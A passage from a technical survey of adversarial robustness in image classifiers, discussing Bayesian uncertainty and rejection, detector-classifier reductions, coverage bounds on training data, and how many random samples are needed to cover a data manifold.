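One could also limit how steeply the output changes. If p changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is the Lipschitz constant, confident answers of opposite classes are at least (1 − 2ε)/L apart. In the example L is 100, which gives a distance of 0.008. Gal and Smith suggest that the Lipschitz constant may be related to a network's uncertainty, but they don't assume a limit on it. Without a limit, continuity guarantees only some positive distance between opposite confident answers. Because pixel values are bounded, every continuous classifier of images has that property,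 including ordinary networks with many adversarial examples.

Lemma 1 doesn't give a minimum radius either. If the balls are tiny, a slight change to a valid input is enough to make the network answer "don't know". Gal and Smith don't count this as an adversarial example, but it reduces robust accuracy, and an attacker may want it. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports such attacks on a small Bayesian network trained on handwritten digits. Perturbations of size 0.5 made the network so uncertain about ordinary digits that its uncertainty was nearly useless for separating them from images of another kind. Making the network confident about those other images was harder.

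### Experiments with sampled networks

Gal and Smith stress that their proof is not an existence proof. They also note that Definition 5 can't hold for every architecture, because it requires uncertainty to grow fast enough with distance from the data.

For their experiments, they needed images with a known probability under the data distribution. They trained a generative network that turns pairs of numbers into images of digits, defined a distribution over those pairs for the digits 0, 1 and 4, and generated 5,000 training images from it. They acknowledge that this dataset doesn't satisfy their own assumption of unambiguous labels. When they attacked an ordinary network, the images became less probable as they became adversarial, even while they still resembled the originals.

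They then trained a Bayesian network using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples networks from the posterior distribution. HMC is accurate but too slow for large networks. The network's epistemic uncertainty was higher for less probable images, as the theory requires.

Gal and Smith also attacked the HMC network with a method that had won a competition in 2017. With a maximum perturbation of 0.1, the attack changed the label in 14 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for an ordinary network. At 0.2, the figures were 32 and 97 per cent. As a control, they added random noise of the same size. The noise changed 10 per cent of the HMC network's labels at 0.1 and 23 per cent at 0.2, but only 3 per cent of the ordinary network's at either size.

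The attack therefore did little better than noise against the HMC network, though noise disturbed that network more than it disturbed the ordinary one. The success rates count every changed label, however unsure the network was, but the theorem concerns only confident answers. The average entropy after the attack is more relevant because it measures how unsure the network was. At 0.2, it was 0.59 for the HMC network and 0.03 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary network was usually wrong and confident, while the HMC network was often unsure.

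Dropout, an approximation that needs less computation, creates varied networks by randomly switching off units. With dropout, Gal and Smith found "holes", regions far from the data where the uncertainty was close to zero. They exploited these with an attack that searches for distant, meaningless images that the network classifies confidently. It succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts, compared with 60 per cent for a standard attack, although they generated only 15 images. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes. On photographs of cats and dogs, it raised the score for detecting adversarial examples from 0.63 to 0.77, where 0.5 is typical of guessing and 1 is perfect.

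Gal and Smith concluded that the main difficulty with Bayesian networks was uncertainty that grows too slowly away from the data, rather than coverage. On this view, practical networks already accept valid inputs well enough but lack the property in Definition 5.

### Stronger attacks

Later experiments were much less favourable. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) trained HMC networks on the MNIST digits and attacked them with perturbations of up to 0.3. Accuracy was 99.3 per cent on clean images and 0.6 per cent under attack, where an ordinary network of the same design scored 1.1 per cent. The paper found no significant difference between the two types of network at smaller perturbations either.

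Their attack used the averaged prediction of ten sampled networks at each step. Gal and Smith had drawn one new network for each gradient calculation, so each step of their attack targeted a single network instead of the average that gives the final answer. Feng and colleagues criticise another group for the same practice but didn't re-examine Gal and Smith's figures. A weak attack may still explain part of the apparent robustness.

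Feng and colleagues re-examined the code behind a companion paper that Smith and Gal published in 2018, which claimed that epistemic uncertainty helps to detect adversarial photographs of cats and dogs. They found several errors, including one in the processing of the noisy comparison images. After they corrected these, detection was no better than chance. They also overturned the experimental results of *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), but did not dispute its theory, which concerns a limiting case.

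The theorem depends on rejection more than on robust accuracy, so Feng and colleagues' detection tests matter most here. They used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and averaged the accuracy on accepted images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5 per cent, a random one 50 and the worst possible one 12.5. Against an attack aimed at both the label and the uncertainty, the three Bayesian methods that need less computation than HMC scored between 18 and 27 per cent on MNIST, so they tended to reject the clean images first. Feng and colleagues say that all the methods failed, but HMC scored 60 per cent on MNIST, somewhat better than chance. It scored 41 per cent on images of clothing.

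Gaussian processes are vulnerable too, even though Gal and Smith use them as the model for how uncertainty should behave. *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017) reported that simple uncertainty thresholds reject adversarial examples in many scenarios. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) searched for inputs that a Gaussian process would misclassify with about 95 per cent confidence and no more uncertainty than it had on the original input. They succeeded every time on small two-class tasks. Bayesian neural networks also misclassified many of these inputs confidently.

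These experiments don't refute the theorem. The networks may not have satisfied Definition 5, or their regions of confidence may have been too close together, which the theorem permits. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### How much does rejection help?

The value of being able to answer "don't know" depends on what the attacker can do. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who can move an input's internal representation any distance, but only in randomly chosen directions. They prove that if a classifier must always answer, this attacker succeeds with a probability of almost a half on nearly all examples of at least one class, however far apart the classes are.

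Nearest neighbour with rejection can withstand this attacker. Let τ be the distance beyond which it answers "don't know", r the distance from the test input to the nearest training example of another class, and m the number of training examples. If the representation has n dimensions and the attacker can use k of them, and τ is small enough compared with r, the probability of a successful attack is at most

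m · (cτ / (r√(1 − k/n)))ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where c is a constant. The distance between classes, which Gal and Smith leave out, appears explicitly as r. A smaller τ makes the classifier more robust but also makes it abstain more often, until it accepts little besides its training examples. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove a related trade-off for a two-class problem, in which greater robustness costs ordinary performance however one chooses the inputs to reject. Gal and Smith's idealised network avoids such a trade-off because its definition and orbit coverage together guarantee the right answer on every valid input.

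Rejection helps much less against an attacker who can move an input in any direction up to a fixed distance. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines a detector as a classifier that can reject inputs. A detector is robust on a valid input x at distance d if it labels x correctly and, for every input within d of x, either gives the same label or rejects. Requiring a correct label on x rules out a detector that rejects everything.

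Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance d/2 on at least as many inputs. Given a possibly perturbed input, the new classifier runs the detector and uses its label if the detector accepts the input. Otherwise, it searches within distance d/2 for an input that the detector accepts and uses the detector's label for that input, or guesses if it finds none.

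Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most d/2. The search can then reach the original x, which the detector accepts, so the search always finds an accepted input. Any input it finds is at most d/2 from the perturbed input and therefore at most d from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so any label it gives there is correct.

A detector that accepts only points exactly on one of the spheres is robust at any distance below 0.3, since a smaller step from one sphere can't reach the other. Tramèr's construction turns this detector into a classifier that assigns a point to whichever sphere is within reach and is robust at any distance below 0.15. This classifier behaves like the perfect rule that separates the spheres at a distance of 1.15 from the origin.

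The search is easy for spheres but usually intractable for neural networks, so the construction rarely gives a practical classifier. Tramèr argues that the construction is still informative because it needs no extra training data, and the robustness of current classifiers seems limited more by data than by computing power. He also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at d/2 yields a detector robust at d.

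Tramèr applied his theorem to 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector was reported to have 75 per cent robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The theorem then implies a classifier with 75 per cent robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 per cent. Most of these detectors had been tested only against attacks that didn't take the detector into account, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

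Tramèr's reduction shows how demanding Gal and Smith's conditions become once they include coverage. A network that meets these conditions, and whose balls are small compared with the distance between the classes, is a detector that is robust on every valid input. Assuming that such a network exists therefore means assuming that, given unlimited computing time, a classifier without a "don't know" option can be perfectly robust at half the detector's distance. Without coverage, the reduction implies almost nothing, because a network that rejects nearly all valid inputs is robust, in Tramèr's sense, on hardly any of them.

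## How closely spaced must training examples be?

Orbit coverage does not depend on distance, since a rotation can carry a training point to the far side of a sphere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define coverage by distance alone. They require the training set to be a δ-cover, meaning that every valid input lies within δ of some training example. How small δ must be depends on how far apart the classes are, how large a change the attacker can make, and the learning method. Coverage is what makes the classifier robust here, unlike in Gal and Smith's theorem.

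### The decision axis and its reach

In this framework each class has its own manifold, and almost every point in the input space is closest to just one of them. The decision axis consists of the exceptions, the points where two or more manifolds tie for closest. For the concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, the axis is the sphere of radius 1.15 halfway between them.

The reach, r, is the shortest distance from a valid input to the decision axis. The midpoint of the shortest line between two classes lies on the axis, so the reach is half the class separation, or 0.15 for the spheres.

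An attacker can move any valid input by up to ε, so a robust classifier must be correct throughout the tube of radius ε around each class. If ε is less than r, the tubes of different classes don't meet, and a classifier that uses the decision axis as its boundary is correct throughout all of them. If ε is greater than r, some points lie in the tubes of two classes, and no classifier can be correct throughout both tubes. The theorems therefore assume that ε is less than r, so they don't apply to classes that touch.

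The decision axis depends on how one measures distance. For images, a common alternative to Euclidean distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give a formula by which, in 500 dimensions, the axis for this measure comes within a Euclidean distance of about 0.033 of the inner sphere, while the Euclidean axis stays 0.15 away. A classifier with the best possible boundary against one kind of attack can therefore be weak against the other, however many examples it was trained on.

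### What a cover guarantees

Theorem 3 in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's paper gives a sufficient δ for each of two learners.

One is nearest neighbour, here without the option to reject an input. Take any point q in the tube of class A. Some valid input x of class A lies within ε of q, and some training example lies within δ of x, so this example is at most ε + δ from q. It must belong to class A, because inputs of other classes are at least 2r from x and δ is smaller than that. For the same reason, every example of another class is at least 2r − ε from q. The nearest example therefore has the right label if ε + δ < 2r − ε, which is the same as

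δ < 2(r − ε).

The paper also allows equality, where a tie is possible.

The other learner is an idealised version of adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, an attack searches the neighbourhood of each training example for inputs that the network gets wrong, and the network then trains on those inputs. The idealised learner always succeeds, so it is correct everywhere within a distance r of each example. Outside these balls it can output anything. The point q is within ε + δ of an example of its own class, so it is certain to lie in one of that class's balls if

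δ ≤ r − ε.

With r = 1 and ε = 0.5, nearest neighbour tolerates a δ of just under 1, and the ball-based learner tolerates 0.5. Neither bound depends on the dimension of the input space, but the number of examples needed depends heavily on the dimension of the manifold. Covering a flat k-dimensional manifold takes a number of examples roughly proportional to 1/δᵏ, so halving δ multiplies that number by about 2ᵏ. This holds even when the examples are placed as efficiently as possible, and random sampling requires more of them.

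The nearest-neighbour result also holds with some noise. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that if the training examples lie up to τ away from the manifold, a δ of 2(r − ε) − τ is small enough.

On the concentric spheres, nearest neighbour would require a δ below 0.2 for an ε of 0.05. The 50 million random points that Gilmer and colleagues used leave almost all of both spheres uncovered at that distance. Their quadratic network still became perfect after training on those points, so a classifier of the right form can classify perfectly without a cover.

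Applying the theorem requires knowing r. Casares and Martin-Delgado (2020), in *A quantum active learning algorithm for sampling against adversarial attacks*, point out that overestimating r voids the guarantee, while underestimating it leads to unnecessary sampling. The obvious estimate is half the smallest distance between training examples of different classes. Because the training set may lack the closest pair of valid inputs, this estimate can be too high but never too low, so using it risks voiding the guarantee. A low guess preserves the guarantee but can require many more examples. If r is 1 and ε is 0.5, a guess of 0.75 halves the permitted δ, which in 10 dimensions means about 1,000 times as many examples.

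### Two parallel planes

The bounds in Theorem 3 hold for manifolds of any shape, so they are often stricter than a particular shape requires. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore work out a case with tighter bounds. In this case, two classes occupy flat, parallel, k-dimensional square patches that are 2 apart, so r = 1.

On a flat patch, a perturbation at right angles to the patch and a gap along it combine by Pythagoras' theorem. A point in the tube is then at most √(ε² + δ²) from an example of its own class, instead of ε + δ. (At the rim, a perturbation can also point outwards along the patch, so the calculation needs examples on the rim as well.) Examples of the other class are at least 2 − ε away. Nearest neighbour therefore needs √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 2 − ε, and the ball-based learner needs √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 1. These simplify to

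δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε) for nearest neighbour, and

δ ≤ √(1 − ε²) for the ball-based learner.

With ε = 0.5, the spacing limit is 1.41 for nearest neighbour and 0.87 for the ball-based learner. Nearest neighbour can therefore space its examples 1.63 times as widely in every direction, so in 10 dimensions the ball-based learner needs 1.63¹⁰, or about 135, times as many. For other values of ε, the factor in k dimensions lies between 2^(k/2) and 2ᵏ. Estimates of k for ImageNet range from 26 to 43. At ε = 0.5, the factor would be about 345,000 for the lower estimate and 1.4 billion for the higher one, but this calculation assumes that the data lie on flat patches, which photographs presumably don't.

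These factors are accurate only for patches much larger than the gaps between examples, since either learner needs just one example for a tiny patch. The 2018 paper omits this qualification. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) restates the result as a rate of growth, which is safer.

The nearest-neighbour limit also assumes that the examples are in the least helpful positions. If each example on one patch sits directly opposite one on the other, every point on one side of the midplane is closer to each example on its own side than to the one opposite. Nearest neighbour is therefore perfect for any ε below 1, even with a single pair of examples.

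### Covering the data and covering its surroundings

In practice, people usually train and test with the same perturbation size, so the balls around the examples have the same radius as the tube. Theorem 5 limits the share of the tube that such balls can fill:

share ≤ π^(k/2) · [Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · nεᵏ/V,

where d is the dimension of the input space, n is the number of examples, V is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The derivation adds up the volumes of the n balls as if none of them overlapped. It then divides by a lower limit for the volume of the tube, which comes from placing a (d − k)-dimensional ball of radius ε at right angles to the manifold at each of its points. For a fixed number of examples, the share tends to zero as the codimension d − k grows.

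On two-dimensional patches with sides of length 20, a grid of 225 examples per patch is a 1-cover, so balls of radius 1 around the examples contain every point of the patches. But those balls fill at most 29 per cent of the tube of radius 1 (the set of points within distance 1 of the patches) at codimension 10, and at most 0.7 per cent at codimension 500. A learner that is correct in every ball therefore has perfect clean accuracy but may still be wrong in most of the tube.

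Theorem 6 counts the balls needed to contain the whole tube. For one of these patches, the minimum is 764 at codimension 10 and about 32,000 at codimension 500, whereas 225 balls cover the patch itself at any codimension. These minimums are relevant only if some balls are centred off the patch. No finite number of balls centred on the patch can contain the tube, because a point at height exactly 1 above the patch is within distance 1 of only one point on it, the one directly below.

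The problem is less severe than these volumes suggest, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional tube lies just beneath its surface. With 3,249 examples on each patch, which form a 0.25-cover, balls of radius 1 fill no more than about 10 per cent of the tube of radius 1 at codimension 500. But they contain the entire tube of radius 0.968, which has only about a ten-millionth of the volume of the radius-1 tube, so an attacker limited to perturbations of 0.95 cannot reach the unfilled part. The volume argument is therefore strongest when the balls are no larger than the attacker's perturbations. If the balls are slightly larger and the examples are dense enough, they contain the whole tube of points the attacker can reach, at any codimension, as Theorem 3 implies.

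### The PLANES experiment

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested adversarial training on the PLANES dataset, which consists of these two patches a distance of 2 apart. They placed the training examples on a grid and the test points at the centres of the grid squares, as far as possible from any example. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units against perturbations of up to 1.

The experiment used three training sets of different densities. For each set, the table shows the largest ε at which the theorems guarantee robustness, using both the general bounds of Theorem 3 and the sharper bounds for flat patches.

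| Training set | Ball-based learner, general | Ball-based learner, flat | Nearest neighbour, general | Nearest neighbour, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-cover (450 examples) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5-cover (1,682 examples) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.25-cover (6,498 examples) | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

With the 1-cover, attacks easily fooled the adversarially trained networks at values of ε below 1, and smaller perturbations were enough at higher codimensions. This is consistent with the theory, because the 1-cover is too sparse for the ball-based learner to have any guarantee at a positive ε. The test points are exactly 1 away from the nearest training examples, so any perturbation perpendicular to the plane moves them out of every ball.

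Nearest neighbour made no errors on the 1-cover at any ε in the experiment, which is better than its bound guarantees. This is probably because the examples on the two planes sit directly opposite each other, as the description of the grids suggests. If so, nearest neighbour would have made no errors even with two examples instead of 450. The result shows that nearest neighbour can be robust at high codimension, but it is a poor test of how many examples the method needs.

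Denser covers helped the adversarially trained networks at low codimension. At high codimension, 14 times as many examples brought only a small improvement, according to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's later paper. This is probably because the real networks fell short of the idealised learner, not because coverage was lacking. With the 0.25-cover, every point within 0.968 of the planes lies inside a training ball, where adversarial training is supposed to correct errors. In a two-dimensional version of PLANES, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that a trained network resisted the attack used in its training better than it resisted two others.

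The later paper replaces the balls with Voronoi cells, each containing the points closer to one example than to any other. The cells fill the whole space, and when examples are dense, each cell stretches far at right angles to the manifold. Training against perturbations within these cells raised accuracy on PLANES, averaged over perturbation sizes, from 0.94 to 0.99 at codimension 10 and from 0.87 to 0.92 at codimension 500.

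The volume argument only partly explains these figures. At codimension 500, the balls fill less than 1 per cent of the tube, yet the networks trained on them were still fairly robust, so the networks must have generalised well beyond the balls. Voronoi training also became less effective as the codimension grew, even though Voronoi cells leave no gaps.

On MNIST, Voronoi training kept 76.3 per cent accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.4 of its range, compared with 2.6 per cent for a network trained against changes of up to 0.3. The two methods tied on CIFAR-10. These figures come from two fairly simple attacks, so stronger attacks might lower them.

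### The CIRCLES experiment

A second dataset, CIRCLES, has two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, so r is again 1. Each circle has 1,000 random training points, which typically form a cover with a δ of about 0.07. This is dense enough to guarantee robustness for both learners at any ε up to 0.9. But when Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on CIRCLES without adversarial training, the networks became steadily less robust as the codimension increased. Nearest neighbour correctly classified nearly all the adversarial examples that fooled the networks.

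They also measured the direction of the adversarial perturbations. Most were within 10 degrees of the normal space, which contains all directions at right angles to the circle. For comparison, the last column shows how often a random direction would be that close.

| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
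| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | More than 99.9% |

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that adversarial perturbations of well-sampled data point away from the manifold. The results at codimensions 1 and 10 support this. The result at codimension 500 adds little support, because nearly every direction there is almost at right angles to the circle, and a random perturbation would usually point away from it too.

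### Networks that stay fragile on well-covered data

Spacing training examples more closely may not make an ordinary network more robust. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer whose training data lie in a flat subspace of the input space. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each hidden unit's weights by adding multiples of training inputs. These inputs have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the perpendicular component of the weights keeps its random starting value. That component has no effect on valid inputs, so measuring clean accuracy can't detect it, but it affects the output once an attacker moves an input off the subspace.

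The argument holds for any number of examples, even for a training set that covers the subspace perfectly. It also fits CIRCLES, where both circles lie in a single plane and the weights for all the other dimensions stay at their starting values.

Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the network's output changes at a rate of at least √(ab/2) per unit of distance in some direction off the subspace. Here a is the share of hidden units active on a valid input, and b is the share of the input space's dimensions perpendicular to the subspace. If half the units are active and b is close to 1, the bound is about 0.5. Images have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a perturbation large enough to change the label can still be small compared with the image.

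Melamed and colleagues also prove that adversarial examples exist, since a steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee that the label will change. Under further conditions, including a codimension far larger than the number of hidden units, moving along a single direction or its reverse changes the label of every valid input. For 100 hidden units, the codimension has to be roughly 64,000, which excludes MNIST with its 784 pixels. They attribute this requirement to their method of proof, and their experiments support this explanation. When they trained a three-layer network on MNIST images reduced to a 32-dimensional subspace, starting with smaller weights in the first layer made the network more robust to perturbations off the subspace, with almost no effect on perturbations within it. In theory, a penalty on large weights also helps, because it shrinks the leftover weights at every training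 step.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this fragility depends on stopping training. If training continued indefinitely, the trained part of the weights would keep growing until the leftover part became negligible. They propose a different cause that persists however long training runs. In their model, the data form clusters, each with a small random offset in the surplus dimensions. Training builds these offsets into the weights, and an attacker can exploit them. They prove that the fully trained network classifies typical new inputs correctly but becomes more fragile as the number of surplus dimensions grows. If the attacker can change every coordinate, the change needed in each one tends to zero.

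Removing surplus dimensions improves robustness less than either explanation suggests, according to Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. They argue that gradient descent learns slowly in directions where the data vary little, and that this makes networks fragile when the other directions aren't enough to separate the classes. Their networks became much more robust on the same data when trained for longer or with methods that correct for the difference in variation.

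All these proofs concern small networks and simple data, and Melamed and colleagues leave open what happens on curved manifolds. For larger networks the evidence is experimental. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that a network recognises as a given class, in a range of publicly available robust models. Random images were farthest from this set where it had the fewest dimensions, and their distance from it was close to zero where it had the most. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* finds that adversarial examples are easier to construct for images with more pixels, across many datasets and kinds of network. It leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

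## How many random examples does coverage take?

A researcher who knows the data manifold can construct a cover, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell did when they placed the PLANES examples on a grid. Most training sets are closer to random samples, which repeat common kinds of input and miss rare ones. Random sampling therefore takes more examples than a planned cover, and how many more depends on whether the theorem requires the examples to cover every valid input or only nearly all of them.

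### Collecting every orbit

Suppose the valid inputs form N orbits, and each training example is equally likely to come from any of them. Finding at least one example of each is the coupon-collector problem. While m orbits are still missing, the next example belongs to one of them with probability m/N, so finding another takes N/m examples on average. Adding up these waiting times gives

N(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ N(ln N + 0.577).

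Covering 10,000 orbits takes about 98,000 random examples on average. The first 5,000 orbits take about 6,900 of these, and the last orbit takes 10,000.

After 98,000 examples there is still a 43 per cent chance that some orbit is missing, because that number is only an average. Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, prove a lemma that gives a guarantee. If there are l sets and each has a probability of at least α, then

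n > (1/α)(ln l + ln(1/η))

random examples include at least one from every set with probability greater than 1 − η. The proof takes two steps. A given set escapes all n examples with probability at most e^(−αn), and the chance that any of the l sets escapes is at most l times that. For 10,000 equally likely orbits, about 122,000 examples are enough for 95 per cent confidence.

Covering most of the probability takes many fewer examples than covering all of it. The expected share of missing orbits, (1 − 1/N)ⁿ as in Dubois and colleagues' result, falls to 1 per cent at about 46,000 examples, where the expected mass coverage is 99 per cent. About 100 of the 10,000 orbits are still missing at that point, and finding them takes more examples than finding the other 9,900 did.

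If the training set covers only 99 per cent of the probability, the idealised network in Gal and Smith's theorem would still have no adversarial examples, because the proof of that does not use coverage, but it might abstain on 1 per cent of valid inputs. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument for nearest neighbour, if a training example lies within the required distance δ of a valid input, the classifier resists every allowed perturbation of that input, whatever the training set lacks elsewhere. Covering 99 per cent of the probability therefore guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 99 per cent. But an attacker who can choose which valid input to start from may choose one that is not covered.

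### Estimating what is missing

The missing mass is the probability that a new input belongs to an orbit without a training example. Computing it exactly requires knowing the distribution, but the Good-Turing estimate approximates it using only the training set. The estimate is the share of training examples whose orbit appears exactly once in that set.

The estimate works because any training example could equally have been the last one drawn. If one example is set aside, the others miss its orbit only when it is the sole example from that orbit. The expected share of such examples among n therefore exactly equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 examples. With 10,000 equally likely orbits and 46,000 examples, about 460 orbits appear exactly once, and 460/46,000 is 1 per cent, which matches the expected missing mass.

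This calculation requires a way to tell whether two examples share an orbit, but not the number of orbits or their frequencies. Telling whether two examples share an orbit is easy for rotations of a sphere but not for photographs. A low estimate can't show that coverage is complete. An orbit with a probability of one in a million has a 91 per cent chance of being absent from 98,000 examples, and its absence doesn't affect the count.

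### Rare orbits

In real data, some kinds of input are more common than others. Under a Zipf distribution, the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common one, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 10,000 orbits, the most common accounts for about 10 per cent of examples and the rarest for about one in 98,000. The table compares the Zipf distribution with equal frequencies.

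| | Equal frequencies | Zipf frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for 99% expected mass coverage | 46,000 | 148,000 |
| Average number of examples to find every orbit | 98,000 | 740,000 |
| Expected orbits missing after 98,000 examples | 0.6 | 1,500 |
| Expected missing mass after 98,000 examples | 0.006% | 2.2% |

If the rarest orbit has probability p, covering every orbit takes at least 1/p random examples on average, because it takes that many to draw one example from the rarest orbit alone.

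Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that this matters in practice because modern image and text datasets have long-tailed distributions, such as Zipf's. He thinks the main obstacle to accuracy is usually a shortage of rare examples rather than noise in the labels. A learner may therefore have to memorise labels to get close to the lowest possible error. He defines memorising a label as predicting it after training on the example, when the learner would be unlikely to predict it if that example were left out of the training data.

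In the Zipf case, about 2,200 orbits have exactly one example after 98,000 examples. Together these orbits make up 3.8 per cent of the distribution, more than the 2.2 per cent in orbits with no example. A learner that treats lone examples as noise loses most of what it could have learned about the tail.

Orbit coverage requires only one example per orbit, so a theorem that relies on it also assumes that the network fits every lone example. This is risky if some labels are wrong. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that mislabelled examples look statistically the same during training as useful examples of rare groups. A network that fits both and is invariant to the transformations will give each wrong label to every point in the mislabelled example's orbit.

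Feldman's argument concerns errors on ordinary inputs, not robustness, and it depends on how the rare groups relate to each other. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets. If a network can combine what it has learned from different rare examples, it may not need an example of every orbit. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation can help with this. Suppose each of 10,000 orbits combines one of 100 shapes with one of 100 textures, all equally likely and independent. Seeing every shape and every texture at least once takes about 590 examples on average, compared with 98,000 for every combination. A theorem that relies on the smaller number needs an assumption about how the network generalises, because the examples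 no longer cover every combination.

### Covering a cube

For coverage by distance, the simplest support is a cube with sides of length 1 in k dimensions. Divide it into small cubes and put a training example at the centre of each. The farthest points of a small cube are its corners, half a diagonal from the centre. If that distance is to be δ, the small cubes must have sides of 2δ/√k, so the number of examples is

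(√k / 2δ)ᵏ.

With δ = 0.1, this gives 50 examples in 2 dimensions, about 175,000 in 5 and about 10¹² in 10. A real grid needs a whole number of examples along each side, which raises these counts somewhat.

Other covers may need fewer examples than the grid. But n balls of radius δ can't cover the cube if their total volume is less than 1, which sets a lower limit on n. The last column of the table shows how many random examples are enough for a cover with 95 per cent confidence, according to the lemma of Niyogi and colleagues.

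| Dimension | No cover can have fewer than | Grid formula | Grid with whole numbers | Enough random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 50 | 64 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 19,000 | 175,000 | 249,000 | 120 million |
| 10 | 3.9 billion | 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

The random counts are so large partly because of the method used to derive them. A random example may land in the corner of its small cube, so the cube's whole diagonal, not half of it, has to be at most δ. That makes the small cubes half as wide as they would be with examples at their centres, and multiplies their number by about 2ᵏ. The lemma then gives the number of examples that will hit every small cube. Fewer may be enough for coverage, because an example also covers parts of neighbouring cubes.

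Mass coverage doesn't require the extra examples needed to fill the last few gaps, but the number of examples it takes still grows exponentially with the dimension. In 10 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 contains at most 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the cube's volume, so an expected mass coverage of 99 per cent takes at least 18 billion random examples.

The reasoning behind the Good-Turing estimate also works for distances. The expected share of training examples with no other example within δ equals the expected probability that a new input would be more than δ from every example in a training set with one fewer example. Anyone can compute this share from the training set alone, unlike the reach or curvature of a manifold.

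### Random points on a manifold

Niyogi and colleagues extend the calculation from cubes to curved manifolds. They wanted to recover a manifold's topology, such as its number of separate pieces and holes, from random points on it. One step in their proof is to show that the points form a cover, and this is the result that matters here. Ferry, Mischaikow and Nanda (2013), in *Reconstructing Functions from Random Samples*, restate it with the constants written out. For a manifold M of dimension k, with δ as the radius of the cover, n independent and uniformly distributed points form a δ-cover with probability greater than 1 − η if

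n > β₁ [ln β₂ + ln(1/η)],

β₁ = vol(M) / [cosᵏ(θ₁) · vol(ball of radius δ/2)],

β₂ = vol(M) / [cosᵏ(θ₂) · vol(ball of radius δ/4)],

where sin θ₁ = δ/4τ, sin θ₂ = δ/8τ, and both balls have dimension k.

The formula comes from the lemma. If balls of radius δ/2 cover the manifold and each contains a training example, every valid input is within δ of a training example. β₁ is an upper bound on 1/α, where α is the smallest share of the manifold that any of these balls contains, and β₂ is an upper bound on the number of balls. The cosines correct for curvature, since a curved surface can have slightly less area inside a ball than a simple comparison with a flat one suggests.

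The length τ describes how tightly the manifold bends and how close it comes to itself. Every point less than τ from the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. For a sphere, τ is the radius. For a manifold in several pieces, τ also depends on the gaps between the pieces. τ differs from Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's r, which depends only on the distances between classes. A class with a sharp fold can have a tiny τ even if every other class is far away. The bound requires δ to be less than τ/4.

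A circle of radius 1 shows how tight the bound is in one dimension. With δ = 0.1, 32 evenly spaced points form a cover. About 270 random points form one with 95 per cent confidence, and the bound gives about 490.

In high dimensions the bound can be far too large, though this may make no practical difference. For example, the inner of the two concentric spheres has 499 dimensions, and nearest neighbour would need a δ of roughly 0.2 for an ε of 0.05. With that δ, the bound is about 10⁵⁰⁴ random points. Comparing areas shows that even the most efficient cover needs at least 10³⁵¹ points, which is already far more than anyone could collect.

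The bound also assumes uniform sampling. The lemma works for any distribution, but α is then the probability of the least likely ball. If part of the manifold is 100 times less likely than under uniform sampling, the bound on the number of examples grows about a hundredfold. If the probability falls to zero towards an edge, as it does for many distributions, the bound can become enormous even on a simple manifold.

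*Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (2011) finds that the sample size from this argument matches the lower limit for any method of recovering topology, up to a logarithmic factor, so a better analysis could not avoid the exponential growth. For covers, the volume argument already shows that the growth is unavoidable.

### Infinite data as a coverage assumption

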